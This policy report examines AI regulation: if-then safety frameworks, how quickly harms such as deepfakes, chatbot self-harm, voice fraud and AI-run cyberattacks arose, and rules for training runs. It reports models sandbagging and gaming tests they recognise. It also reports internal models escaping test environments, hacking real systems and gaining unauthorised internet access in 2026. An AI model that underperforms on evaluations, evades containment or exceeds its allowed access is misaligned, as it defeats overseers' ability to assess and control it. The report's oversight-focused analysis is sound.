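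For most risks, Shah and colleagues favour "observe and mitigate", which means releasing a technology in stages, watching for harm and then tightening the safeguards. They think premature rules often backfire and, like Cochrane, cite the deregulation of American airlines. But they consider this approach inadequate for severe harm, which they define as an incident that significantly harms humanity. They would prepare now for severe risks if they can foresee how AI might gain the necessary abilities, and defer the others. Their plan covers AI systems that do research much as people do, for instance, but defers systems that edit their own weights.

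Deferring action on a risk is safe only if some warning comes before the harm. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general abilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This assumption allows for fast progress, since several gradual steps could fit into a few months if AI speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind hopes to keep up by using AI to speed up safety research too. A legislature has no equivalent, so a government that follows the company in deferring risks should defer fewer of them or prepare its response in advance.

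### If-then rules

If-then rules are one way to prepare. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the researcher Holden Karnofsky, who gave the idea its general form, argued that people could agree on such a rule without agreeing on whether the danger is near. Someone who thinks the dangerous ability will never appear should expect the rule to impose very little burden. The 17 researchers proposed something similar in 2024, a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a specific ability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses.

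So far, companies have mostly written these rules for themselves. Twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of those frameworks contain if-then commitments. For example, if a model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, OpenAI would halt its further development until its safeguards met a set standard.

Each company usually chooses which warning signs will trigger its safeguards. The international report found that developers' frameworks define their thresholds differently, and that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the ability it names. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. If their rules had required proof that it had, the same inconclusive tests would not have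 triggered those safeguards.

A warning sign has to be measured early enough to act on. Google's framework includes an alert threshold below the level it considers critical. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed this threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, and Google said a revision within the next few months might reach the critical level. A few months' warning is useful if the protections are ready, but it is probably too short for a government that has yet to draft a law. A company that runs its own tests also decides how thorough they are, so a legal rule would need outside testers with enough access to repeat them.

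Some commitments also promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Amazon promises not to deploy a model above its thresholds without adequate safeguards, but does not commit to halting development. It is also unclear whether Amazon's promise covers internal deployment. Anthropic had committed to pausing development if its safety measures were inadequate, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026, citing collective action problems, according to the updated text of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. That reason has some merit, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind the others. But a promise that a company can withdraw as the danger approaches gives the public little protection, and only a law could bind its competitors too.

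The most serious technical problem with testing is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In experiments, some models have also performed below their ability in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. This makes a reassuring result much less valuable as evidence, but a test that reveals a dangerous ability is still good evidence, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks.

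A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if a model may be sandbagging, or hiding its abilities during the test. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test detects the ability 90 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2 percent. If sandbagging cuts the detection rate to 40 percent, a clean result lowers it only to 13 percent. A rule that accepts a clean result in both cases would, in the second, let through a model more than five times as likely to be dangerous.

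A model can game tests of behaviour more easily than tests of ability, because it only has to behave well whenever it suspects a test, whereas hiding an ability requires it to underperform on purpose. An if-then rule should therefore have triggers besides test scores, such as incidents during internal use, and should not treat passing a test as proof of safety.

### Amodei's stages

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei describes how Anthropic's position changed with the evidence. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected that AI might one day help make biological weapons or escape human control, but it could not tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the main dangers. Amodei says Anthropic's voluntary policy had this problem more than once, and that under a fixed list of requirements,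 those that hardly matter could easily take up 95 percent of the effort.

Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, including one that California passed in 2025. These laws would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. Lawmakers could later use that evidence to write more precise rules. By June 2026 Amodei thought it was time for those rules. He cited Mythos Preview as proof that AI models now matter for national security, and called for mandatory tests, with the government able to block a release. He said a third stage might follow if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, but he did not want to legislate for it yet.

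Anthropic has a large interest in this debate. It built the model he offers as evidence, sells competing products, and drafted a bill it intends to support with substantial funding. The rules might suit Anthropic better than its rivals. His argument, like Casado's, should be judged by checking the evidence. Some outsiders can check whether Mythos Preview breaks into software, because Anthropic gave them access. His expectation that biological risks may follow soon is harder to check.

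Even if Amodei is right about the risks, regulating in stages had a drawback. He worries that governments' first steps towards binding rules are at least a year behind the technology. Part of the reason may be that the transparency laws did not say which test result or incident would bring in the next set of duties, so the argument over whether the evidence was strong enough had to start again in 2026. Amodei also says his third stage may come "perhaps relatively soon", but does not name an observation that would show it had arrived.

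## How quickly have harms from AI appeared?

Amodei worries that governments are at least a year behind AI. One way to check is to compare four dates for each past harm: when the public could first use the AI capability involved, when it first harmed someone outside a laboratory, when the harm grew sharply, and when a government first adopted a binding rule. Fraud, hacking and harassment were illegal long before AI, so only rules that lawmakers or agencies wrote or reinterpreted with AI in mind count here.

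### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person, made with AI. In late 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of well-known actresses, and within weeks there was a free app for making more. The harm began as soon as the technology was public. Virginia made it a crime to share such images in July 2019, about 19 months later, but the United States had no federal law on them until May 2025. These laws applied to the people and websites that spread the images, not to the software used to make them.

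The harm grew most when a large social network built the software into its platform. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that from late December 2025, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress real women and children in photographs, and estimates that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, included images of men and children and estimated a total of 3 million in 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

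The CCDH worked from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in that period. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. A sample of that size gives a reliable total if the classification is right. The estimate of 23,000 images of children is less precise because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction. The CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the users' requests, so it could not tell how many of the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* noted. The images of children would be a serious harm even if most of the adults had consented, which seems very unlikely.

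X restricted the feature on 14 January, 16 days after the CCDH's sample period started. The EU took until 7 May to agree on a ban, which Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) linked to the outrage over Grok. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the episode began and nine years after the first deepfakes.

Eleven months is quick for a law, but EU legislators could add the ban to an amending bill that was already in progress. The European Commission had proposed the bill on 19 November 2025, before the Grok episode, as part of a package to simplify the EU's AI rules (dates from ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026)).

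The ban also covers more than apps made only to undress people. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), companies may not put a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures against such images. If that duty had applied in December 2025, X would have had to consider misuse before it offered the feature. The law came too late to cover the first 3 million images.

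### Chatbots and self-harm

Companion chatbot apps had existed since at least 2017, but fluent chatbots reached a mass audience in late 2022, with Character.AI and ChatGPT. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot. His widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot.

In October 2024 an American mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death in August 2025. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed that November, four of them over deaths. The families allege that the chatbots deepened the users' distress or failed to direct them to help. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case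 and several others, so no court ruled on what caused the deaths in those cases.

Chat records can establish what a chatbot wrote to someone, but not what that person would have done without it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But about one in twenty American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so many such conversations would occur among 800 million weekly users even if the chatbot made nobody worse. Some chatbots may also help. In a trial of 210 adults that Dartmouth researchers published in 2025, symptoms of depression fell more among people who used a purpose-built therapy chatbot than among people on a waiting list. That result may not carry over to general-purpose chatbots.

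When a company changes how its chatbot responds to people in distress, it could get better evidence by introducing the change for half of its users first and comparing the two groups. However, only the company can run that comparison, and it has little reason to publish a bad result.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's rule came 32 months after the Belgian report and 13 months after Garcia's lawsuit. Legislators in both states acted on alleged harm, before anyone had proved the cause. Because the chatbots' role in the deaths is disputed, someone who wants to wait for observed harm would have to decide whether the states acted too early.

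### Imitated voices and faces

In 2017 a Canadian start-up, Lyrebird, demonstrated software that could imitate a person's voice from a minute of recorded speech. The first well-known fraud attributed to such software came two years later, in March 2019, when the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to a criminal after a phone call in what sounded like his German boss's voice. The firm's insurer blamed AI, though nobody published proof.

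Harms from AI are often hard to prove. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported attacks in which criminals used AI or may have used it, has five entries for 2023, all involving a fake voice or face. The list classes only one as confirmed. It classes the best-known case, in which an American mother heard what seemed to be her kidnapped daughter on the phone, as suspected.

The sums increased in January 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fakes. Later that year, criminals tried to impersonate the chief executives of LastPass, WPP, Ferrari and Wiz, and failed each time. The fakes are getting harder to recognise, at least in still pictures. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that American adults correctly identified images from early versions of the Midjourney image generator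 71 percent of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Nobody has a good total for these frauds. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion (Coleman, *The Chart Never Dips*, 2026), but those figures cover every kind of internet crime. Many victims also never report the crime. In a February 2026 poll, only 28 percent said they had reported a scam to local or state authorities, and 15 percent to federal ones (AP-NORC, *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*, 2026).

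China adopted the first major rule on deepfakes, which from January 2023 required labels on them and consent from people whose faces or voices a service imitates. A few months later, a man in the Chinese city of Baotou lost 4.3 million yuan, about $600,000, to a caller who used a deepfake of his friend's face. A labelling rule doesn't stop criminals who ignore it, but it may lead honest companies to build tools that are harder to misuse. The EU's labelling duty for deepfakes began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

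American regulators were much faster on one narrow issue. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covered AI voices. Congress had already given the agency the power to do this, so it only needed to interpret the old statute.

### Cyberattacks

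From November 2022, anyone could ask ChatGPT for help with code. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft named five government-linked hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models, mostly for research, translation and simple programming. OpenAI thought its models gave such users only limited help.

By 2025 AI was carrying out parts of cyberattacks. Anthropic reported in August that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it described a campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic sees the evidence first-hand because the attackers used its product, but outsiders have only its account of who was targeted and who was responsible.

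The compilers of *AI Hacking Incidents* sort their 289 entries by how much the AI did.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out part or all of the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

At the rate so far, 2026 would end with about 200 reports, more than seven times the 2024 figure. Reports would be doubling roughly every eight months, which is between the two growth rates in the earlier illustration of a harm that grows before a rule takes effect. Some of this growth may reflect better reporting, since AI companies have published more about misuse since 2024 and security firms now look for signs of AI. Only 57 of the 289 entries come from two or more independent publishers. The change in the last column is harder to attribute to better reporting, because an attack run largely by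 AI is no easier to notice than one in which a criminal asked AI for advice.

Measurements of what models can do don't depend on people reporting harms. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gives them hacking tasks at several difficulty levels. Models completed about a tenth of its apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half in 2025. The institute estimated that the length of the tasks models could finish without help, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months.

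In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of the institute's expert-level tasks. No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025. It also became the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result shows what the model could do against a weakly protected company but not how it would fare against a well-protected one.

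The size of this jump depends partly on the comparison. Epoch AI combines many cyber tests into one index, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores of 157 for OpenAI's best model in March, 165 for Mythos Preview in April and 171 for the best models by late October. Mythos Preview's score was thus 8 points above that of OpenAI's best model a month earlier, while the top score rose only 6 points over the following six months. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, scored 162, so without Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a slightly weaker model would still have appeared at about the same time. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, which makes small differences unreliable.

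The first large effect was on defenders, because Anthropic's partners were using the model to find and repair flaws. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious software flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. Disclosure usually comes with a repair, so in the long run this should make software safer. In the short run, criminals can also learn from it where to look on computers whose owners have not installed the repair.

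Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share of American adults affected. Polls would miss a theft from a company if its customers never heard about it, and because the June poll came two months after Mythos Preview, the comparison could miss an earlier rise. Still, a large increase in attacks on the public would probably have shown up.

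In this case a rule came before the jump in ability. From August 2025, the EU required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks such as cyberattacks, although the Commission could not enforce this until August 2026.

### The lags compared

For each harm, the table lists the first rule aimed at it, even if that rule was narrow. For cyberattacks, the first documented harm is the first confirmed use of a chatbot by hackers, which may have caused no damage.

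| Harm | Public ability | First documented harm | Sharp growth | First binding rule | From first harm to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Late 2017 | Late 2017 | December 2025 | July 2019, Virginia; December 2026, EU ban on the tools | 19 months; 9 years |
| Chatbots and self-harm | Late 2022 for fluent chatbots | March 2023 (alleged) | Lawsuits from late 2024 | November 2025, New York | 32 months |
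| Voice and video fraud | 2017 for voices | March 2019 | January 2024 | January 2023, China; February 2024, US ruling on automated calls | 46 months; 59 months |
| Cyberattacks | November 2022 | February 2024 | 2025 and 2026 | August 2025, EU duties on developers | 18 months |

In every row, the first harm appeared within about two years of the ability, and for sexual deepfakes it appeared within weeks. The growth of harm after that was less regular. Deepfakes existed for eight years before anyone made millions of them in a fortnight, which happened mainly because a popular service, Grok, offered the tool to everybody. A government that watched only for new abilities could have missed this, because specialised apps could already do what Grok did.

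The lags also don't measure how well the rules worked. Virginia acted fairly quickly, but its law did not stop the spread of sexual deepfakes.

### Lost entry-level jobs

Job losses have appeared more slowly and are harder to attribute to AI. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. Axios reported in "1m+ missing jobs" (November 2026) that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had gained 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations found that the gap came from hires that companies never made, and they named AI as a possible cause.

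If companies are hiring less rather than dismissing more, young people looking for a first job probably bear much of the loss. That fits the widening gap among young workers that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes to AI. Such harm is also easy to overlook, because someone who was never hired has no redundancy notice as evidence of it.

The timing makes it less likely that AI explains most of the gap. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, and 8.7 percent of firms used AI in 2023, compared with 20.2 percent in 2025, according to the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026). Other possible causes are the sharp rise in interest rates by April 2023 and overhiring by many technology companies during the pandemic. AI may well account for more of the shortfall in 2026 than it did at the start. The size of the shortfall also depends on the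 trend it is measured against, because there would be a gap even if employers hired fewer office workers for other reasons.

The public fears more harm than this evidence shows. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, half of Americans worried that AI could put someone in their household out of work (The Star, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). Amodei, who expects large job losses, wants governments to improve their employment statistics, since they hold data that AI companies lack. People who expect small losses should also want better statistics.

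### Harms that came late, or that AI did not cause

The most important forecast to check is about biological weapons. In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate committee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. In June 2026, a month before that period ended, he was still describing biological risks as something that might come soon.

His forecast was about ability, so the absence of attacks does not refute it. Anthropic and other developers added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, in Anthropic's case against meaningful help to someone with basic scientific training. The direct evidence is more reassuring. Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial to measure the marginal risk, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory working on harmless stand-ins for the steps in producing a virus. It reported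 in February 2026 that 5.2 percent of those with AI and the internet completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone.

Few people in either group succeeded, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and the group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual steps. The models dated from mid-2025 and are now several generations old. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn beginners into capable virologists, but it provides little evidence about current models or about people who already have training.

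People can also blame AI for harm it did not cause. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press reported in "Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes" (November 2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its own.

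But there was an indirect connection, because organisations were hurrying to repair the flaws that AI had found, and a hurried repair can break something else. The US director of national intelligence attributed the security agency's outage to this kind of work. A law against AI-assisted attacks would not have prevented the outage, but more time between the discovery of a flaw and its disclosure might have.

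### What incident counts measure

People usually cite incident counts as evidence that AI harms are growing. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review submitted cases, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It had recorded fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD's monitor, which automatically gathers cases from news articles in many languages, recorded a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month.

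The OECD's monitor records nearly as many cases in a month as the AI Incident Database does in a year. Their counts differ too much for both to be measuring the number of AI harms in the world, and probably neither does.

A count based on press reports equals the number of harms multiplied by the share that journalists report. If that share had risen from, say, 20 to 31 percent in 2025, the database would have grown by 55 percent even with no change in the number of harms. The share probably did rise, because newspapers covered AI much more. Stanford HAI also notes that the database favours English-language media and highly visible incidents. A chatbot's odd remark to a celebrity is much more likely to make the news than a scammer's use of a fake voice to rob a pensioner in a small town.

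The Grok episode shows other problems with the count. The OECD's monitor has at least two entries for it, dated two days apart: OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026) and OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). The count can therefore include one event twice, yet 3 million images add no more to it than two minor mishaps would. The second entry's summary, written by an AI system, described all 3 million images as non-consensual, which the CCDH had not established. The count peaked in January 2026, the month of the Grok story, and coverage of the story may have raised the total.

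What counts as an AI harm is also a matter of judgement. In September 2026 the home page of the AI Incident Database featured incident 1697, in which a Californian police officer used a network of number-plate cameras to track a woman he was seeing. The cameras use AI to read plates, but the officer did the stalking, and he could have done much the same with an older database.

Incident counts for recent years are also incomplete. Editors keep adding old cases, so the figures change even for past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The latest year's count is therefore lower than it will be later, which works against the upward bias from growing attention.

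The counts are poor evidence for how fast harm is growing, though they are still useful as a list of what can go wrong, and a sudden cluster of similar cases is worth a regulator's attention. An official who wants to measure that growth would do better with repeated surveys of the public, like the ones on cyber incidents, or with a rule requiring companies to report every case above a fixed level of damage.

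### How fast abilities spread

A new ability does more harm once many people can afford it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

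The cost of matching a model's score falls by about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that score, but by less than 5-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors arrive. If the ability is dangerous, its price drops fastest while officials are still working out what the model can do.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found the price per token, the unit of text that companies charge for, fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another that it cites found falls of about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another. None of these studies measured the cost of an attack, which also involves choosing a victim, avoiding detection and collecting the money. Cheaper AI reduces the cost of only those steps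 that AI can do.

Falling prices matter less if the company selling the model can refuse a customer, but nobody can do that with an open-weight model. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, five points below Mythos Preview. The best closed models had gained about two points a month since March. If open models keep a similar pace, one as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would be free to download around the beginning of 2027, about nine months after Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release.

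On general ability, the gap is smaller than the six to seven months in cyber. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of the best open one. On 3 December the gap was 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at release, and there is no clear trend since 2024. These figures count from public release, and a company may have had an equally good model in private for some time before. A government that learned of an ability during internal testing would therefore have longer to prepare than one that learned of it at launch.

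Most individuals can't run the most capable open-weight models, which need expensive servers. But the best models that run on a single consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. The EU's ban on nudification tools addressed an obvious harm and was fast for a law, but it began to apply a little over a year after the Commission proposed the bill it was part of. In that time, an ability that only a few companies had at the start could have reached home computers.

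## Why regulate training runs, and what would the rules require?

Once people can run a model with a dangerous ability on home computers, a government can do little except prosecute those who misuse it. Supporters of rules on training runs want governments to act earlier, while a single company still holds the model.

### The argument for starting at training

A model gets its abilities in training, and even its developer can't reliably predict them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for rules on developers, gives this unpredictability as one of its main reasons for regulating before release. Tests during training are the first chance to find out what a new model can do. Some dangers arise after training, however. Grok's image tool did most of its harm because X offered it to everybody, and a rule on training would probably have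 missed that.

Once a model is trained, its weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. If the weights are stolen or published, nobody can recall the copies. A thief would get most of a model's value by taking it when it was nearly finished, and a security rule that applied only from release would come too late to prevent that.

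A model can also do harm before its developer releases it. Companies let new models write code, run experiments and use internal computers, often for hours without anyone approving each step. If a model behaves badly, it may damage the company's systems or break into someone else's.

Finally, large training runs are easier to regulate than most things people do with computers. Only a few companies can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one, and the chips fill buildings that can draw as much electricity as a small city. But inspectors can't tell from electricity use whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and the amount of computing is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be.

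All of this supports some kind of rule before release and shows that one is feasible for the largest runs. It doesn't settle how strict the rule should be, since someone could accept every step of the argument and still want only a register.

### What happened inside AI companies in 2026

Until 2026, the evidence that an unreleased model might do harm came mainly from theory and staged tests. That summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal testing environments, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing a task, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

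OpenAI tightened its test security after the Hugging Face attack, but the upgrades were not enough (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). In September, one of its internal models exploited a mistake in a network's configuration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused some training for the second time that year while it strengthened its safeguards. In October, it said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

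The next month, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). They said that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. The fears of anonymous employees are weaker evidence than a documented escape, because outsiders can't check which models these people had seen or how many colleagues disagreed. Still, Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

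A rule that applied only from release onward would not have covered any of the escapes. Supporters of waiting could reply that OpenAI paused even though no law required it to. But its first repair failed, and the public had to rely on the company to disclose what had happened.

### The possible duties, from lightest to heaviest

The proposals differ in what they would require of a developer at each point and in how officials would check compliance. A law could combine several of them.

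| Duty | Before the run | During the run | After the run | How officials check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Gives notice of the run's size, place and purpose | Reports major changes | Files test results; says who uses the model | Compare the filing with records of chip sales and rentals |
| Security | Isolates the training computers and tests the defences | Limits access to the weights; watches what the model does | Protects every copy; reports thefts and escapes | Hire hackers to try to get in, and to get data out |
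| Tests at intervals | Agrees on the tests and the intervals | Tests snapshots of the model | Tests the finished model, and again after updates | Send outside evaluators to repeat some of the tests |
| Licensing | Submits a safety plan and waits for approval | Keeps to the conditions; stops if the agency says so | Applies again before deployment | Inspect, fine or withdraw the licence |
| Chip-based verification | Declares its chips | Keeps a record of training while the chips log what they run | Hands the record to inspectors | Sample the chips and rerun parts of the training |
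| Cap or halt | Shows that the run will stay below the limit | Stops at the limit | Does not train the model past the limit | Track chips and inspect data centres, including those abroad |

### Registration and security

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a confidential register for the United States, much like the one Toner and Fist considered. To hide a training run, a developer would also have to hide the thousands of chips it had bought or rented from one of a few suppliers. A law could also bar businesses from buying services that rely on an unregistered model, which would give them a reason to check.

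Officials learn from a register that a model exists and what its developer thinks of it, but not whether the developer is right. The register would also hold commercial secrets and give foreign spies a list of targets, so the agency would need very good security.

Security rules for training have to guard against both theft and the model escaping. Lorica considers them the least controversial of the current proposals, because much of what they require is basic security practice. He says OpenAI now surrounds its training computers with several layers of isolation and uses its strongest models to attack them. He would also require companies to watch for unauthorised activity by AI agents and to report serious incidents with internal models. He considers it an open question how much of a report to publish, since the details could help attackers.

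One simple precaution is to limit how fast data can leave the training computers, which exchange huge amounts of data with each other but need to send very little outside. If the outgoing connection carries at most one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy those 2 terabytes of weights, which gives the company time to notice. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

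OpenAI's failed upgrade showed that an inspection before the run is not enough. Anthropic has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious, but it suggests that even a company with a strong interest in security had many problems left to fix.

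### Tests during the run

Regular tests during training could reveal a dangerous ability before the model is finished, but the interval between tests matters. Suppose a 12-week run uses computing power at a steady rate, and a rule requires a test whenever the total doubles. Tests might then fall after 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 weeks, leaving the model untested for six weeks between the last two. Spacing tests this way makes some sense because abilities tend to grow with each doubling of compute rather than with each week. But a thief could steal the model, or the model could escape, in only a few days, so it would be safer to require a test at each doubling or every two weeks, whichever comes first.

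Early snapshots are also hard to test, because before post-training a model may fail at tasks it is capable of doing. Evaluators have to give a snapshot some quick extra training to see what it can do, which takes staff and chips away from the main run.

The auditor must also be sure it is testing the right model. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one weight would change the hash. If the developer sends the auditor a snapshot's hash, the auditor can later confirm that staff are using the same model that passed the tests, without holding the weights.

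### Licences

Anderljung and his colleagues wanted governments to set safety standards, require registration and reporting, and make sure developers comply. For compliance, they suggested that governments consider licences for deploying frontier models and perhaps for training them. They also warned that licensing could favour established companies.

An agency that licensed a run in advance could judge only the developer's plan, security and past record. A more useful licence would come in stages, with the agency deciding after each round of tests whether the run could continue. Slow decisions would be expensive. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips would cost the developer $4.8 million a day, though it would lose less if it could switch them to other work while it waited.

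The agency would also need agreed tests, thresholds and qualified assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology noted in its review of OpenAI's framework that policymakers would have to do much of the work of putting these in place. Passing a licensing law before they are ready would cause the delays that critics fear.

Regulating training runs also faces a constitutional objection in the United States. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called a draft bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that the state would stop speech before publication. Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, dismissed this as the sort of thing Cato always says. That is a weak reply, but the objection applies more naturally to publishing a model than to training one, since a rule about locks on a data centre doesn't restrict anyone's speech.

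### Checking the chips

A government may not trust a developer's own account of its training runs, and it will trust a rival government's account even less. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a Google DeepMind model, proposes a way for inspectors to check. Each AI chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the training, including the data, the code and regular snapshots of the weights. Inspectors would read the logs of a random sample of chips and ask the developer to account for every fingerprint. They would then rerun short stretches of the recorded training to check whether it produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large undeclared stock.

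Random sampling works well here because large runs need many chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 10,000 of them for nine months. If inspectors pick 30 chips at random, the chance that none of them was used in the secret run is 0.9^30, about 4 percent. Newer chips are faster, so a secret run would need fewer of them and inspectors would have to sample more.

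The main difficulties are technical. The chips need logging software that their owner can't disable, and millions of chips already in use weren't designed for it. Reinforcement learning is also harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model spends much of the run generating answers, as it does for customers.

### Caps and halts

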